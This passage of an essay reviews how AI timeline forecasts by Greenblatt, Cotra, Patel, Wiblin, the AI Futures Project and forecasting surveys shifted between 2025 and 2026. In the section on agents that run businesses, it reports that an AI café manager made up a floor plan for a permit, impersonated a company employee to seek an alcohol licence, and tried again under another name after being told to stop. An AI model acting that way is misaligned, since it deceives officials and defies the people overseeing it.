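- It cut its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. This was a judgement, based partly on the first two changes and partly on a fresh look at old data.
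- Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This was a judgement about what the measurements mean.

The team had other reasons to favor earlier dates. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Some AI company researchers whom the team respects had also repeated their predictions of very early dates. The team gave these predictions only a little weight because many other researchers disagree.

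By August the team was less dependent on time horizons. Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on uplift. In its simple form, the second assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so that a factor of 1, which means no help at all, counts as zero:

t = D × log2[(U − 1)/(u − 1)]

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift an Automated Coder would give, and D is the doubling time of uplift minus one. Kokotajlo used u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5 months. The wait is then 5 × log2(19), or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

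The forecast date depends on the value used for today's uplift, which is uncertain. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the bottom of a range from METR's newer study of programmers, as roughly the lowest plausible value. Using it in the formula moves the date to 2030. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, which moves the date to autumn 2027. METR thought its own figures were too low, because programmers who find AI most useful were less willing to work without it. Anthropic's employees may well overestimate how much AI helps them.

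All three methods gave similar dates in the full model, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker support than three separate studies would give, because the methods share one model of how fast AI improves and the same people chose the inputs. They acknowledged that they might have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they had tried not to look at the results first.

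Kokotajlo's median moved to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030. The team called the overall change slight, and part of it may not have come from evidence. Before August, the forecasters had not agreed on whether their forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. From then on, all the forecasts assumed that nobody would. A forecaster who had allowed for a slowdown would get an earlier date just by adopting the new assumption.

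### The November revision

The team's most recent revision, on 10 November 2026, responded to METR's study of Anthropic. METR attributed about 80% of the doubling in pace there to AI, so Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. This is close to 2^0.8, or about 1.74, which is four-fifths of a doubling on a logarithmic scale.

The new estimate contradicted a model the team had updated less than three months earlier. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. The error was in the part the team had revised most in December, which was how much AI speeds up research before it can replace programmers. That revision had reduced the speed-ups, so the team may have overcorrected.

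On this measure the world was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in August the team had found events moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. The August grade averaged many predictions, while the November finding was about a single quantity for which the team had a new estimate. The difference does not necessarily mean that the pace of research changed that much in three months.

The team tried several methods before concluding that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

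| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend researchers' reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the old model with a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

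The last method needs the most caution. If a model gave an event less than a 4% chance, keeping only the runs where it happened discards more than 96% of the runs. That is sensible if the model is basically sound and only its inputs were off, but if its structure is wrong, the surviving runs may match November's figure for the wrong reasons and give a bad date. When the team also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the predicted date moved later. The team's attempts to explain the model's failure were preliminary and reached no firm conclusion.

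Most of the other methods don't count AI's further acceleration of research, which would make their dates too late. But they rely heavily on evidence from Anthropic, some of it reported by its own staff. At the bottom of METR's range, a 1.3-fold acceleration, the same calculation leaves a factor of about 1.2 for AI's contribution, which would have been much less surprising. METR had better access than most outsiders, though, as Mother Jones reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic.

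Mowshowitz, who was not part of the project, put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thought people should have made a large part of this update months earlier.

### Dividing a revision into data, method and definition

A commenter on the January 2026 post wanted to know which facts or ways of thinking had changed, not just the new dates. Anyone who has a forecaster's old and new models can work out what changed.

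A forecaster comparing her old and new dates must first check that both are for the same milestone and the same statistic, such as the median, and rest on the same assumptions about deliberate slowdowns. If she has switched from forecasting a superhuman coder to forecasting an Automated Coder, she should also give her new date for a superhuman coder. The difference between her two new dates is due to the change in definition. She should then subtract from the remaining change whatever shift the passing of time alone would have caused.

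Next, she runs the old forecasting model on the new data without changing anything else. She attributes any change in the forecast to the data, and any further change when she switches to the new forecasting model to the method. By this rule, Kokotajlo's decision to require a one-year time horizon instead of a three-year one counts as a change of method. Opus 4.6 prompted the decision, but his old forecasting model had no rule for lowering the requirement in response.

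The order of the steps can change the answer. A simplified version of Kokotajlo's April revision uses a plain exponential trend and starts from January 2026:

| 80% horizon required | 5.5-month doubling | 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | November 2029 | October 2028 |
| One year | February 2029 | April 2028 |

The total shift is about 19 months. If he changes the doubling time first, that change accounts for 12 or 13 months and the lower requirement for about six. If he lowers the requirement first, that accounts for almost nine months and the doubling time for about ten. Neither order is more correct than the other, so he should report both results or average them. The requirement would matter less in his real model, which has a steeper curve.

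Any new data about AI in the revision is relevant to everyone's timeline, but a correction to the model is relevant only to people who relied on the old one or made the same mistake themselves. A change of definition should not move anyone's forecast of the original event.

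## Why forecasts lengthened in 2025 and shortened in 2026

Most people who lengthened their timelines in 2025 had no written model like the AI Futures Project's. Many of them were reacting to things AI systems still could not do, and no graph of time horizons would have resolved their doubts.

### Training that did not carry over to messy work

Many people in the industry had hoped that RL on mathematics and code would also make reasoning models better at work that is harder to check. Wiblin explained in January 2026 that this had seemed likely because earlier training to follow instructions had improved models at almost everything users asked for.

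Broad generalisation did not recur in 2025. Models became much better at mathematics, logic and code, but they still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened his timeline, because he thought it ruled out one plausible route to unexpectedly fast progress.

His reasoning doesn't depend on a trend line. Suppose a forecaster gives broad generalisation a 20% chance, and thinks AGI by 2030 is 60% likely with it and 20% likely without it. Her overall probability of AGI by 2030 is 28%. If she then rules out broad generalisation, that probability falls to 20%, even if every benchmark score matches her expectations.

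Wiblin also relied on Toby Ord's arguments about cost. He thought more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from letting them think for longer. Developers could increase thinking time from zero to about a minute, but he said the world had too few chips to give models 10 or 100 minutes for ordinary questions.

### Learning on the job

In a 2025 essay on his site, Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argued that the main obstacle was continual learning, the ability to keep improving through experience after training. He had spent over a hundred hours getting models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated their work five out of ten, and it stayed at that level. If he corrected a model's first few paragraphs, its later suggestions improved, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. He compared this to teaching the saxophone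 by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next student written notes.

Patel gave even odds that AI would be able to handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it would learn any white-collar job as quickly as a person by 2032. He thought that if AI progress stopped, existing models would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment.

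By December, Dwarkesh Patel was arguing against people who expected AGI soon because of RL. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he pointed out that AI companies were paying for practice environments that taught models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

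Patel illustrated the problem with a dinner conversation. A biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem they could easily train a model to solve. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and Patel thought human workers were valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for every small part of their job.

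An AI company could accept that and still expect AGI soon if it believed it only had to train an AI researcher, which would then work out continual learning. Patel found this very implausible, because a researcher without a child's basic learning abilities would have to solve a problem that people have not solved in most of a century. He added that a company with this plan would not need to teach its models to use PowerPoint.

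Two forecasters had already replied to Dwarkesh Patel's June essay. An *AI 2027* co-author agreed with most of it but expected human-like learning by the end of 2028, because automated coding would speed up the required research. Ryan Greenblatt thought people and AI differed only in degree. In his view, people, like AI, notice when something has gone well and adjust, but they judge their own work more reliably and learn more from each example. He expected AI R&D to be fully automated before AI matched the best humans at learning from few examples. He also thought that software agents usually failed because they were confused or bad at long tasks, which better models might fix without continual learning.

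### Usefulness behind benchmark scores

Patel said that in 2025 models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. In his December essay on Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude below the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year because the models were far less capable than those workers. He didn't think slow adoption by businesses explained the gap. Skilled immigrants find work quickly, and he thought an AI with the same abilities would be even easier to take on, since it could read a company's entire message history in minutes.

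The gap was smaller than that, but still roughly a thousandfold. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, put the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $30.5 billion a year in December 2025.

Cotra's own forecasting record was the reverse of Patel's summary. In December 2024, she overestimated models' 2025 scores on almost every benchmark but underestimated revenue, which she put at about $17 billion. She suspected that her revenue forecast was too low partly because her starting figure was too low. Even so, customers were finding AI more useful than she had expected.

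Patel's complaint is more convincing for benchmarks meant to represent jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* discusses GDPval, an expensive OpenAI test of realistic tasks from many occupations. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval shortly after OpenAI released it, yet AI's effects on the economy remained small.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and the coding agents

In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would take another decade to work. Two months later he tried the new coding agents, compared them to a powerful alien tool, and said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. In his July account, Wiblin attributes the change to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November. He says tens of thousands of programmers using it through Claude Code found they could leave it to work on substantial projects alone. Some posted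 games and apps it had built over 10 or 20 hours from one short prompt.

Wiblin recorded his explanation of the pessimism on 29 January, when this reversal was already under way. He mentioned the new agents, but said that if they worked, it would be because Anthropic had trained them on such tasks, not because reasoning had generalised. He may well be right, and the cause matters for predicting which other jobs AI will learn next, and how soon. But people can judge whether AI can now do programming jobs without knowing how it learned to.

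By July Wiblin could see no progress on continual learning or the other supposed blockers. The best explanation he had found was that developers had again used more data, computing power and RL. Mistakes became rare enough that handing a well-specified task to an AI was finally quicker than doing it oneself.

A simple calculation shows how gradual improvement can produce such a sudden change of opinion. Suppose a job takes a programmer T hours. Describing it to an agent and checking the result takes c hours, and if the agent fails, she does the job herself. With a chance of success p, she should expect to spend c + (1 − p)T hours, so the agent saves her time only if:

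p > c/T

If a worker needs two hours to describe an eight-hour job to an agent and check the result, delegating the job saves her time on average only if the agent succeeds more than 25% of the time. An agent that improves from a 20% success rate to 40% therefore starts to save her time. If describing and checking take six hours, the agent has to succeed more than 75% of the time, and the same improvement doesn't help her. Programmers can often check code quickly by running tests, so they would notice better agents before most other workers did.

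### Whether the blockers were solved

Solving the blockers seems to have been unnecessary for this kind of programming, since nobody had visibly solved them. Patel had partly allowed for this in his June essay on Dwarkesh Podcast. He doubted that an AI could store what it learned on a job in a written summary, but he made an exception for software engineering because so much of it is already text. Even in software engineering, he had seen Claude Code undo a hard-won improvement after the summary no longer included the reason for it.

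Patel's revenue forecast fared worse. In December he expected that by 2030 AI companies would have made significant progress on continual learning and be starting to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Seven months later, Wiblin reported that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on track for over $200 billion a year by the end of 2026. If they get there, Patel's forecast will have been about four years too late, and the companies will have reached that revenue without the progress on continual learning he expected to come first. But he had also said that this much revenue would fall well short of AGI, so the miss doesn't refute his view that automating all knowledge work will take longer.

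### Greenblatt's revision

After GPT-5, Greenblatt put the chance of full AI R&D automation by the end of 2028 at 15%. In a spring 2026 post for Redwood Research, he nearly doubled it, to slightly below 30%. He gave 30% for "parity", the point where an AI company would do better to fire everyone in AI research than to go back to the AI of 2020. He gave perhaps 26% for full automation, where firing them would slow progress by only about 5%.

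Going from 15% to 26% doubles the odds and returns him almost exactly to the 25% he gave at the start of 2025, before he lengthened his timeline. But the new estimate covers less than three years instead of four, so he expected somewhat faster progress than he had originally.

Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 beat his expectations. He would not have found that very significant alone, but then Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again. He had also seen agents do software jobs that would take people months or years. Claude had written a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, almost entirely by itself. In his own tests on two projects of 3 to 30 person-years each, agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. He also expected bigger training runs in 2026, and now thought progress that year would be faster than in 2025 instead of slower.

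He thought his clearest error was about software jobs that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected time horizons on these jobs to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they now seemed about 20 times as long. For a model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks, that raises the estimated horizon on these jobs from 48 hours to 240, or six working weeks.

Greenblatt's Redwood Research post explains the difference by how agents work on such jobs. The agent writes a set of tests, then keeps changing its program until more of them pass. Suppose a program must pass 500 tests, and each attempt to fix one has a 60% chance of working. An agent that can't check its work has practically no chance of getting all 500 right. If it can see each failure and try again without breaking anything else, it needs about 830 attempts, which would be tedious for a person but takes an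 AI little effort.

When a task is easy to check, an agent can use tests to find its mistakes, and developers can use the same tests to train the model. Greenblatt believed that growth on these tasks was already faster than exponential, because an agent that reliably notices and fixes its mistakes can in principle keep working indefinitely. This supports the disputed curve in *AI 2027* for easily checked tasks, but it is weak evidence about work in which the agent can't recognise its mistakes.

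Most AI research takes a lot of resources or judgement to check. Greenblatt thought agents could help by building internal tools, writing faster code from a precise specification and running experiments that take few resources to check. On a hard AI research task, his agents made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. They were poor at finding ideas and choosing between them, and spent a lot of time waiting for experiments to finish.

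He thought agents' taste and judgement were improving substantially more slowly than their general abilities. At the current rate, they seemed at least several years from matching the best human researchers at choosing experiments. But he thought much of current progress came from fairly uninteresting work, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste might still speed up progress a lot. He called his probabilities unstable and said he had shifted them towards somewhat later dates in the week before he published.

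### Cotra's revision

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted on Planned Obsolescence that METR's longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Opus 4.5 then held the record at just under five hours. The long-run trend of a little less than two doublings a year implied slightly under 20 hours, but she raised her figure because recent growth might have been faster. She gave a 20% chance that the horizon would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40.

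In February, Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, meaning it could complete roughly half of software tasks that take people that long. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* says it no longer seemed very plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. The revised guess was a time horizon of over 100 hours by then, if anyone could measure it. The post doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally but describes the results behind it as impressive. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, though only four reliably.

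Her January forecast was too low if METR's estimate was roughly right. A 12-hour horizon would grow to 32 hours in ten months at the old seven-month doubling time, or to 68 hours at a four-month doubling time. Reaching 100 hours would require doubling about every 3.3 months. But when METR left out its public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon was only about seven hours. At the old doubling time, that would grow to about 19 hours by December, which is still within her January range.

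In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra also gave a reason to expect faster growth in the length of tasks AI agents can complete as those tasks get longer. Debugging a single error can't usefully be split between people, but a year-long project is often a bundle of tasks that take a few weeks each. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might act as managers, dividing up large projects and keeping careful records. She doubted this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

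She left her 10% chance of nearly full AI R&D automation by the end of 2026 unchanged. Other forecasters had told her that 10% was a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 it seemed about right to her again. Automation would still require a surprising improvement in research judgement and creativity, and she thought it much more likely within three or five years. But she could no longer point to any solid trend that ruled it out for 2026. Paul Christiano, quoted by Wiblin, similarly observed in March that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends.

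Cotra's probability is hard to compare with Greenblatt's, even after allowing for the two-year difference in dates, because their thresholds differ. She counts research as almost fully automated when firing all the technical staff at the leading company would slow progress by less than 25%, whereas he used 5%. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she warned that for someone with a timeline of a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median. She thought AI alone might be able to make some progress within a couple of years, but that it might take a couple more before removing the AI would hurt more than removing the people.

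### Agents that run businesses

The main evidence against shortening forecasts by much came from tests of messier work. Wiblin compared five of these tests, most of which he thought were more realistic than ordinary benchmarks.

| Test | Work | Result by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Well-defined tasks from 44 occupations | Graders prefer the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time |
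| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | About $10,000; its creators think a good human would make over $60,000 |
| AI Village | Real projects, such as fundraising and events | $2,000 raised for charity; an event in a park that 23 people attended |
| Andon Labs | Run a real café and a real shop | Both open, both losing money |
| AA-Briefcase | A month of office work from thousands of messy files | The best model completes a whole task about 3% of the time |

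Mona, the AI manager of the Andon Labs café in Stockholm, hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and usually ordered the day's food on time. It also invented a floor plan for a permit application and impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence. When told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. It bought 120 eggs although the café could not cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

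The losses are weak evidence about AI, because most new cafés run by people also fail and nobody ran a second café for comparison. Mona's mistakes are better evidence, since few competent managers would make them. In the San Francisco shop, the AI handled daily operations fairly well but did almost no long-term planning. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent.

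Low scores on messy tests can also hide progress. If each task has 30 independent requirements and a model meets each one 89% of the time, it will complete the whole task about 3% of the time. At 95%, it will complete the task 21% of the time. Wiblin saw clear improvement in how agents approached messy work, with their failures becoming ordinary rather than catastrophic. But the tests differ too much from coding benchmarks to show whether the gap between messy and tidy work is growing or shrinking, and he considered this one of the most important open questions in forecasting AI.

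### How much AI sped up research

Reports from inside Anthropic in mid-2026 were mixed. Staff were each producing eight times as much code as 18 months earlier, most of it written by Claude. In cases where Anthropic's researchers had chosen a poor direction, the company found that Claude Mythos would have suggested a better one 64% of the time. But where researchers thought they had chosen well, AI had a better idea only 20% of the time, as judged by AI. By Wiblin's figures, always following the model would beat the researchers' own choices more than half the time only if they chose poorly in more than two-thirds of cases.

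The evidence that Mythos marked an acceleration was mixed. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos represented about six months' progress in two months on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while outsiders estimated that it was roughly on trend on Epoch AI's own version. His best guess was that the results differed because Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks. According to Wiblin, progress returned to its earlier rate over the following two months, even though Anthropic's staff were using Mythos in their research. He suspected that the jump was a one-off gain from a much larger model, but warned that he had only two data points.

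In July Anthropic judged that its new Claude Opus 5, which was about as good at AI research as Mythos 5, was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. The model also did not cross Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI. That summer, a forecaster could reasonably have cited these results as a reason not to shorten timelines by much. The reason became weaker in November, when METR published its study of the company.

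Ramez Naam argued that OpenAI's agents were improving slowly at real research, based on the tasks they complete 80% of the time. Their results at a success rate of about 25% were better. Replacing researchers requires the higher success rate, but the lower one may be enough to speed them up if describing and checking a task takes less than a quarter of the time needed to do it.

A large speed-up in individual tasks may also have little effect on overall progress. A researcher told Wiblin that some doctoral work that took a year a decade ago would now take an afternoon, partly because of shared code. However, AI as a whole had not advanced hundreds of times faster as a result.

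### Whether lengthening was a mistake

The argument about generalisation was reasonable in 2025 and still mostly holds. Developers got good coding agents by training heavily on coding, and agents remained much worse at running a café. The mistake was to assume that every useful agent needs broad generalisation or continual learning. Greenblatt had recognised this in June 2025, when he replied to Patel that other weaknesses were holding software agents back.

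Part of the cost argument rested on a mistake in method. Wiblin withdrew much of the argument in July because of Woodruff's comparison of AI and human costs, which did not require a better model.

Greenblatt's return to his original probability does not show that he was wrong to lower it. Under conservation of expected evidence, a forecaster at 15% has up to a 58% chance of later reaching 26%. In August 2025 he had seen no sign of the very fast progress he had considered possible, and by March 2026 he had seen several. But the repeated surprises suggest that he had been expecting too little from each new model, as he acknowledged for software that is easy to check.

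Wiblin shortened his timeline by about a year over the first half of 2026. In January he would have been shocked by fully automated AI research in 2027. By July he could imagine it in 2027 and found it plausible in 2028, but he still thought there was a real chance it wouldn't arrive until the mid-2030s. He saw useful agents, revenue, Anthropic's reported speed-up, Mythos and cheaper thinking time as reasons for earlier dates, and poor results on messy work as a reason for later ones. Many people cited the doubling of time horizons every four months, but it didn't change his forecast because he had expected it.

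How much of the 2025 lengthening a forecaster should have reversed depends on what she was forecasting. For the automation of programming, she had good reason to reverse most of it, because the missing abilities turned out to matter much less than people had thought. For AI that can do any office job, she should have reversed much less, because Patel's objections still apply. Full automation of AI R&D falls somewhere in between. Wiblin points out that nobody outside the AI companies knows how much training on checkable tasks improves judgement in other areas. If the effect is small, AI could become far better than people at programming but remain mediocre at choosing experiments.

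## The direction of past forecasting errors

In early 2026, new models repeatedly beat the expectations of forecasters such as Greenblatt and Cotra. A forecaster whose errors are usually in the same direction should correct for them before the next model arrives. Under conservation of expected evidence, she should not hold a forecast that she expects, on average, to revise in one direction. But forecasters have made large errors about AI in both directions.

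### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the standard example of AI arriving later than forecast. Pushing Pixels' *Hindsight 2021* (2021) quotes a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, who wrote in September 2016 that a fully autonomous fleet would provide most Lyft rides within five years. By the end of 2020, Lyft's rival Uber had sold its self-driving unit.

In April 2016, Paul Christiano gave a 60% chance that driverless ride-hailing would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. He had lowered his estimate to 50–60% by mid-2017 and to below 50% by 2018. He conceded his dozen or so bets on the forecast in *Self-driving car bets* (2023), when Phoenix was arguably the only city that qualified.

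Looking back, he thought he should have said 30–40%. He had spent only 10–20 hours on it, and sceptics working in the field knew about obstacles they could not easily explain. But he thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, since the technology was nearly ready and the pandemic had set ride-hailing back.

That July he also made a new forecast, with a median of two and a half years for driverless cars to reach ten of the country's 50 largest cities. Almost three years later, the driverless-car company Waymo listed 11 of them, though Christiano thought a few still had waiting lists. An event he had expected within about seven years therefore took about ten. He also judged that driverless cars had spread faster than most technical people expected in 2016. If so, many sceptics were wrong too, in the opposite direction from Lyft's co-founder.

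Christiano learned from the bets that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than benchmark scores suggest. He thought the gap would vary by job, because a driver has to avoid rare mistakes without a chance to check her decisions, whereas a programmer can write tests and think again. The experience made him more cautious about AI in general, but he still gave a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert.

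### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, can do anything a person can do at a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that millions of copies could run at 10 to 100 times human speed.

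In November 2025, Greenblatt proposed a way to check Anthropic's prediction in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He thought powerful AI should be able to automate virtually all of AI R&D, all the remote scientific work of a typical company or laboratory, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he will count the prediction as false. He gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

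Greenblatt gave the prediction a 6% chance of coming true. Anthropic gave no clear probability, so he assumed about 50% for its view. A failure would be about 1.9 times as probable on his view as on Anthropic's (0.94/0.50), while a success would be about 8 times as probable on Anthropic's view as on his (0.50/0.06). A failure should therefore make people only moderately more inclined to trust Greenblatt's view of AI progress over Anthropic's, but a success should make them reconsider his view completely.

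To avoid waiting until 2027, he worked out what would have to happen first. Research engineers would have to be working almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September, and AI would have to fully automate their work by December. A 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold speed-up, but METR estimated that by October the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The two figures are compatible because faster engineers do not speed up research in proportion. In July, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research staff.

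Anthropic's predicted date has not passed, but it will very probably turn out to be too early. For AI research alone, it may be only months too early. Most of the AI Futures Project's November estimates for a Superhuman AI Researcher fall between July 2027 and mid-2028.

Anthropic expected too much progress, but Greenblatt's main argument against its forecast relied on one that proved too low. He pointed out that simply extending METR's trend gave an 80% time horizon of only three hours by the end of 2026. METR reported one of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, almost eight months early.

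### The Forecasting Research Institute's results

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants, including experts on the subjects it covered and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the first 38 questions to resolve. The table shows the probability each group had given to what AI achieved.

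| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would occur. But better language models contributed to all of them. If the results always occurred together, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, or about one in 43. Counting these as four separate errors would be a mistake, because the superforecasters badly underestimated one development.

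The same participants expected green technology to advance faster than it did. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air, and the experts were again further off. The experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because they were more optimistic about technology in general.

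AI continued to beat the Forecasting Research Institute's later forecasts. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey, run from 20 November to 20 December 2025, in which experts predicted the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed.

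The test that seems to show five years of progress in a few weeks is small. GPT-5.2 got its score on the problems for the third quarter of 2025, and according to a reader's comment, that set had only 15 hard problems. The top four models had each solved one when the experts made their forecasts, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A forecast of 14% is equivalent to about two, so the experts missed by about three problems. Later models may score lower because the organisers keep changing the set, but the forecasting question will still count at least 33%.

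In April and May 2026, when the record for METR's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the record at the end of the year. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, METR's long-run trend. Doubling every four months would have brought the record to more than six hours. METR published its figure for Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

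The experts also gave 2030 as their median date for an eight-hour horizon. Starting from 1.5 hours, even the slow trend reaches eight hours in September 2027. A forecaster who accepts both of the experts' medians therefore has to expect progress to slow sharply after 2026. The superforecasters said 2028, which requires much less of a slowdown.

### The 2025 survey

People who follow AI more closely did much better. AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of whom it recruited through its newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (AI Digest, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025), and OpenAI announced o3 partway through. The results below are from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

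| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, then 72% with o3 | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 41% |
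| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts show no strong bias. Two were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. Some respondents underestimated Cybench because they thought companies would avoid reporting scores that made their models look dangerous.

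For revenue, forecasters started from an outdated baseline of $4.7 billion. OpenAI's part of that figure dated from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the correct total for December at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct baseline. The outdated baseline therefore explains about 40% of the error, and the rest came from growth that hardly anyone expected.

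The survey also recorded how people responded to a new model. Before o3, their median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the final result. After o3, it was about 10% too high, a slight overreaction that still brought it closer to the result. Part of the overreaction may have come from o3's 24% score, which OpenAI had measured. Epoch AI's tests of o3 gave at most about 19%.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate at predicting benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter. In the tournament, too, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of disaster by 2100.

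### Dates that keep moving

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers on when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the dates by which researchers thought this was 50% likely.

| Survey | Date |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
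| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

AI Impacts published the last result in September 2026 but had collected the answers in December 2024. The forecast therefore moved from 2047 to 2042 before GPT-5, the longer timelines of 2025 and the reversal of 2026. The change spanned much of the lull after GPT-4, when people like Gietelink Oldenziel were moving their dates later.

The date has moved earlier in every survey, although the passage of time alone can only push it later. This is some evidence that researchers had been too cautious. But the revisions don't prove the earlier forecasts wrong, because nobody will know which date was closest until the event happens. AI Impacts also surveys different people each time. For the latest survey, it wrote to 19,874 addresses and received responses from about 10% of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those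 companies now publish less.

The wording of the question makes a much larger difference. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the median answer was 2098, 56 years later than the median for the question about tasks. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts does not fully understand why the two answers differ so much.

The forecasting site Metaculus continuously updates its median for the first general AI system, but this forecast has similar problems. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the question's definition is too strict because it requires robotics, which is lagging, and too loose because it doesn't require the ability to carry out long projects or make new scientific discoveries. A system could therefore meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The site's forecasters are also unusually interested in AI.

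*A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) points out that a median forecast can move just because different people have answered, so tracking individuals is safer. Lifland and Kokotajlo both moved to later dates in 2025 and to earlier dates in 2026. Their revisions don't show the steady drift that AI Impacts found.

### Whether benchmarks run ahead of real use

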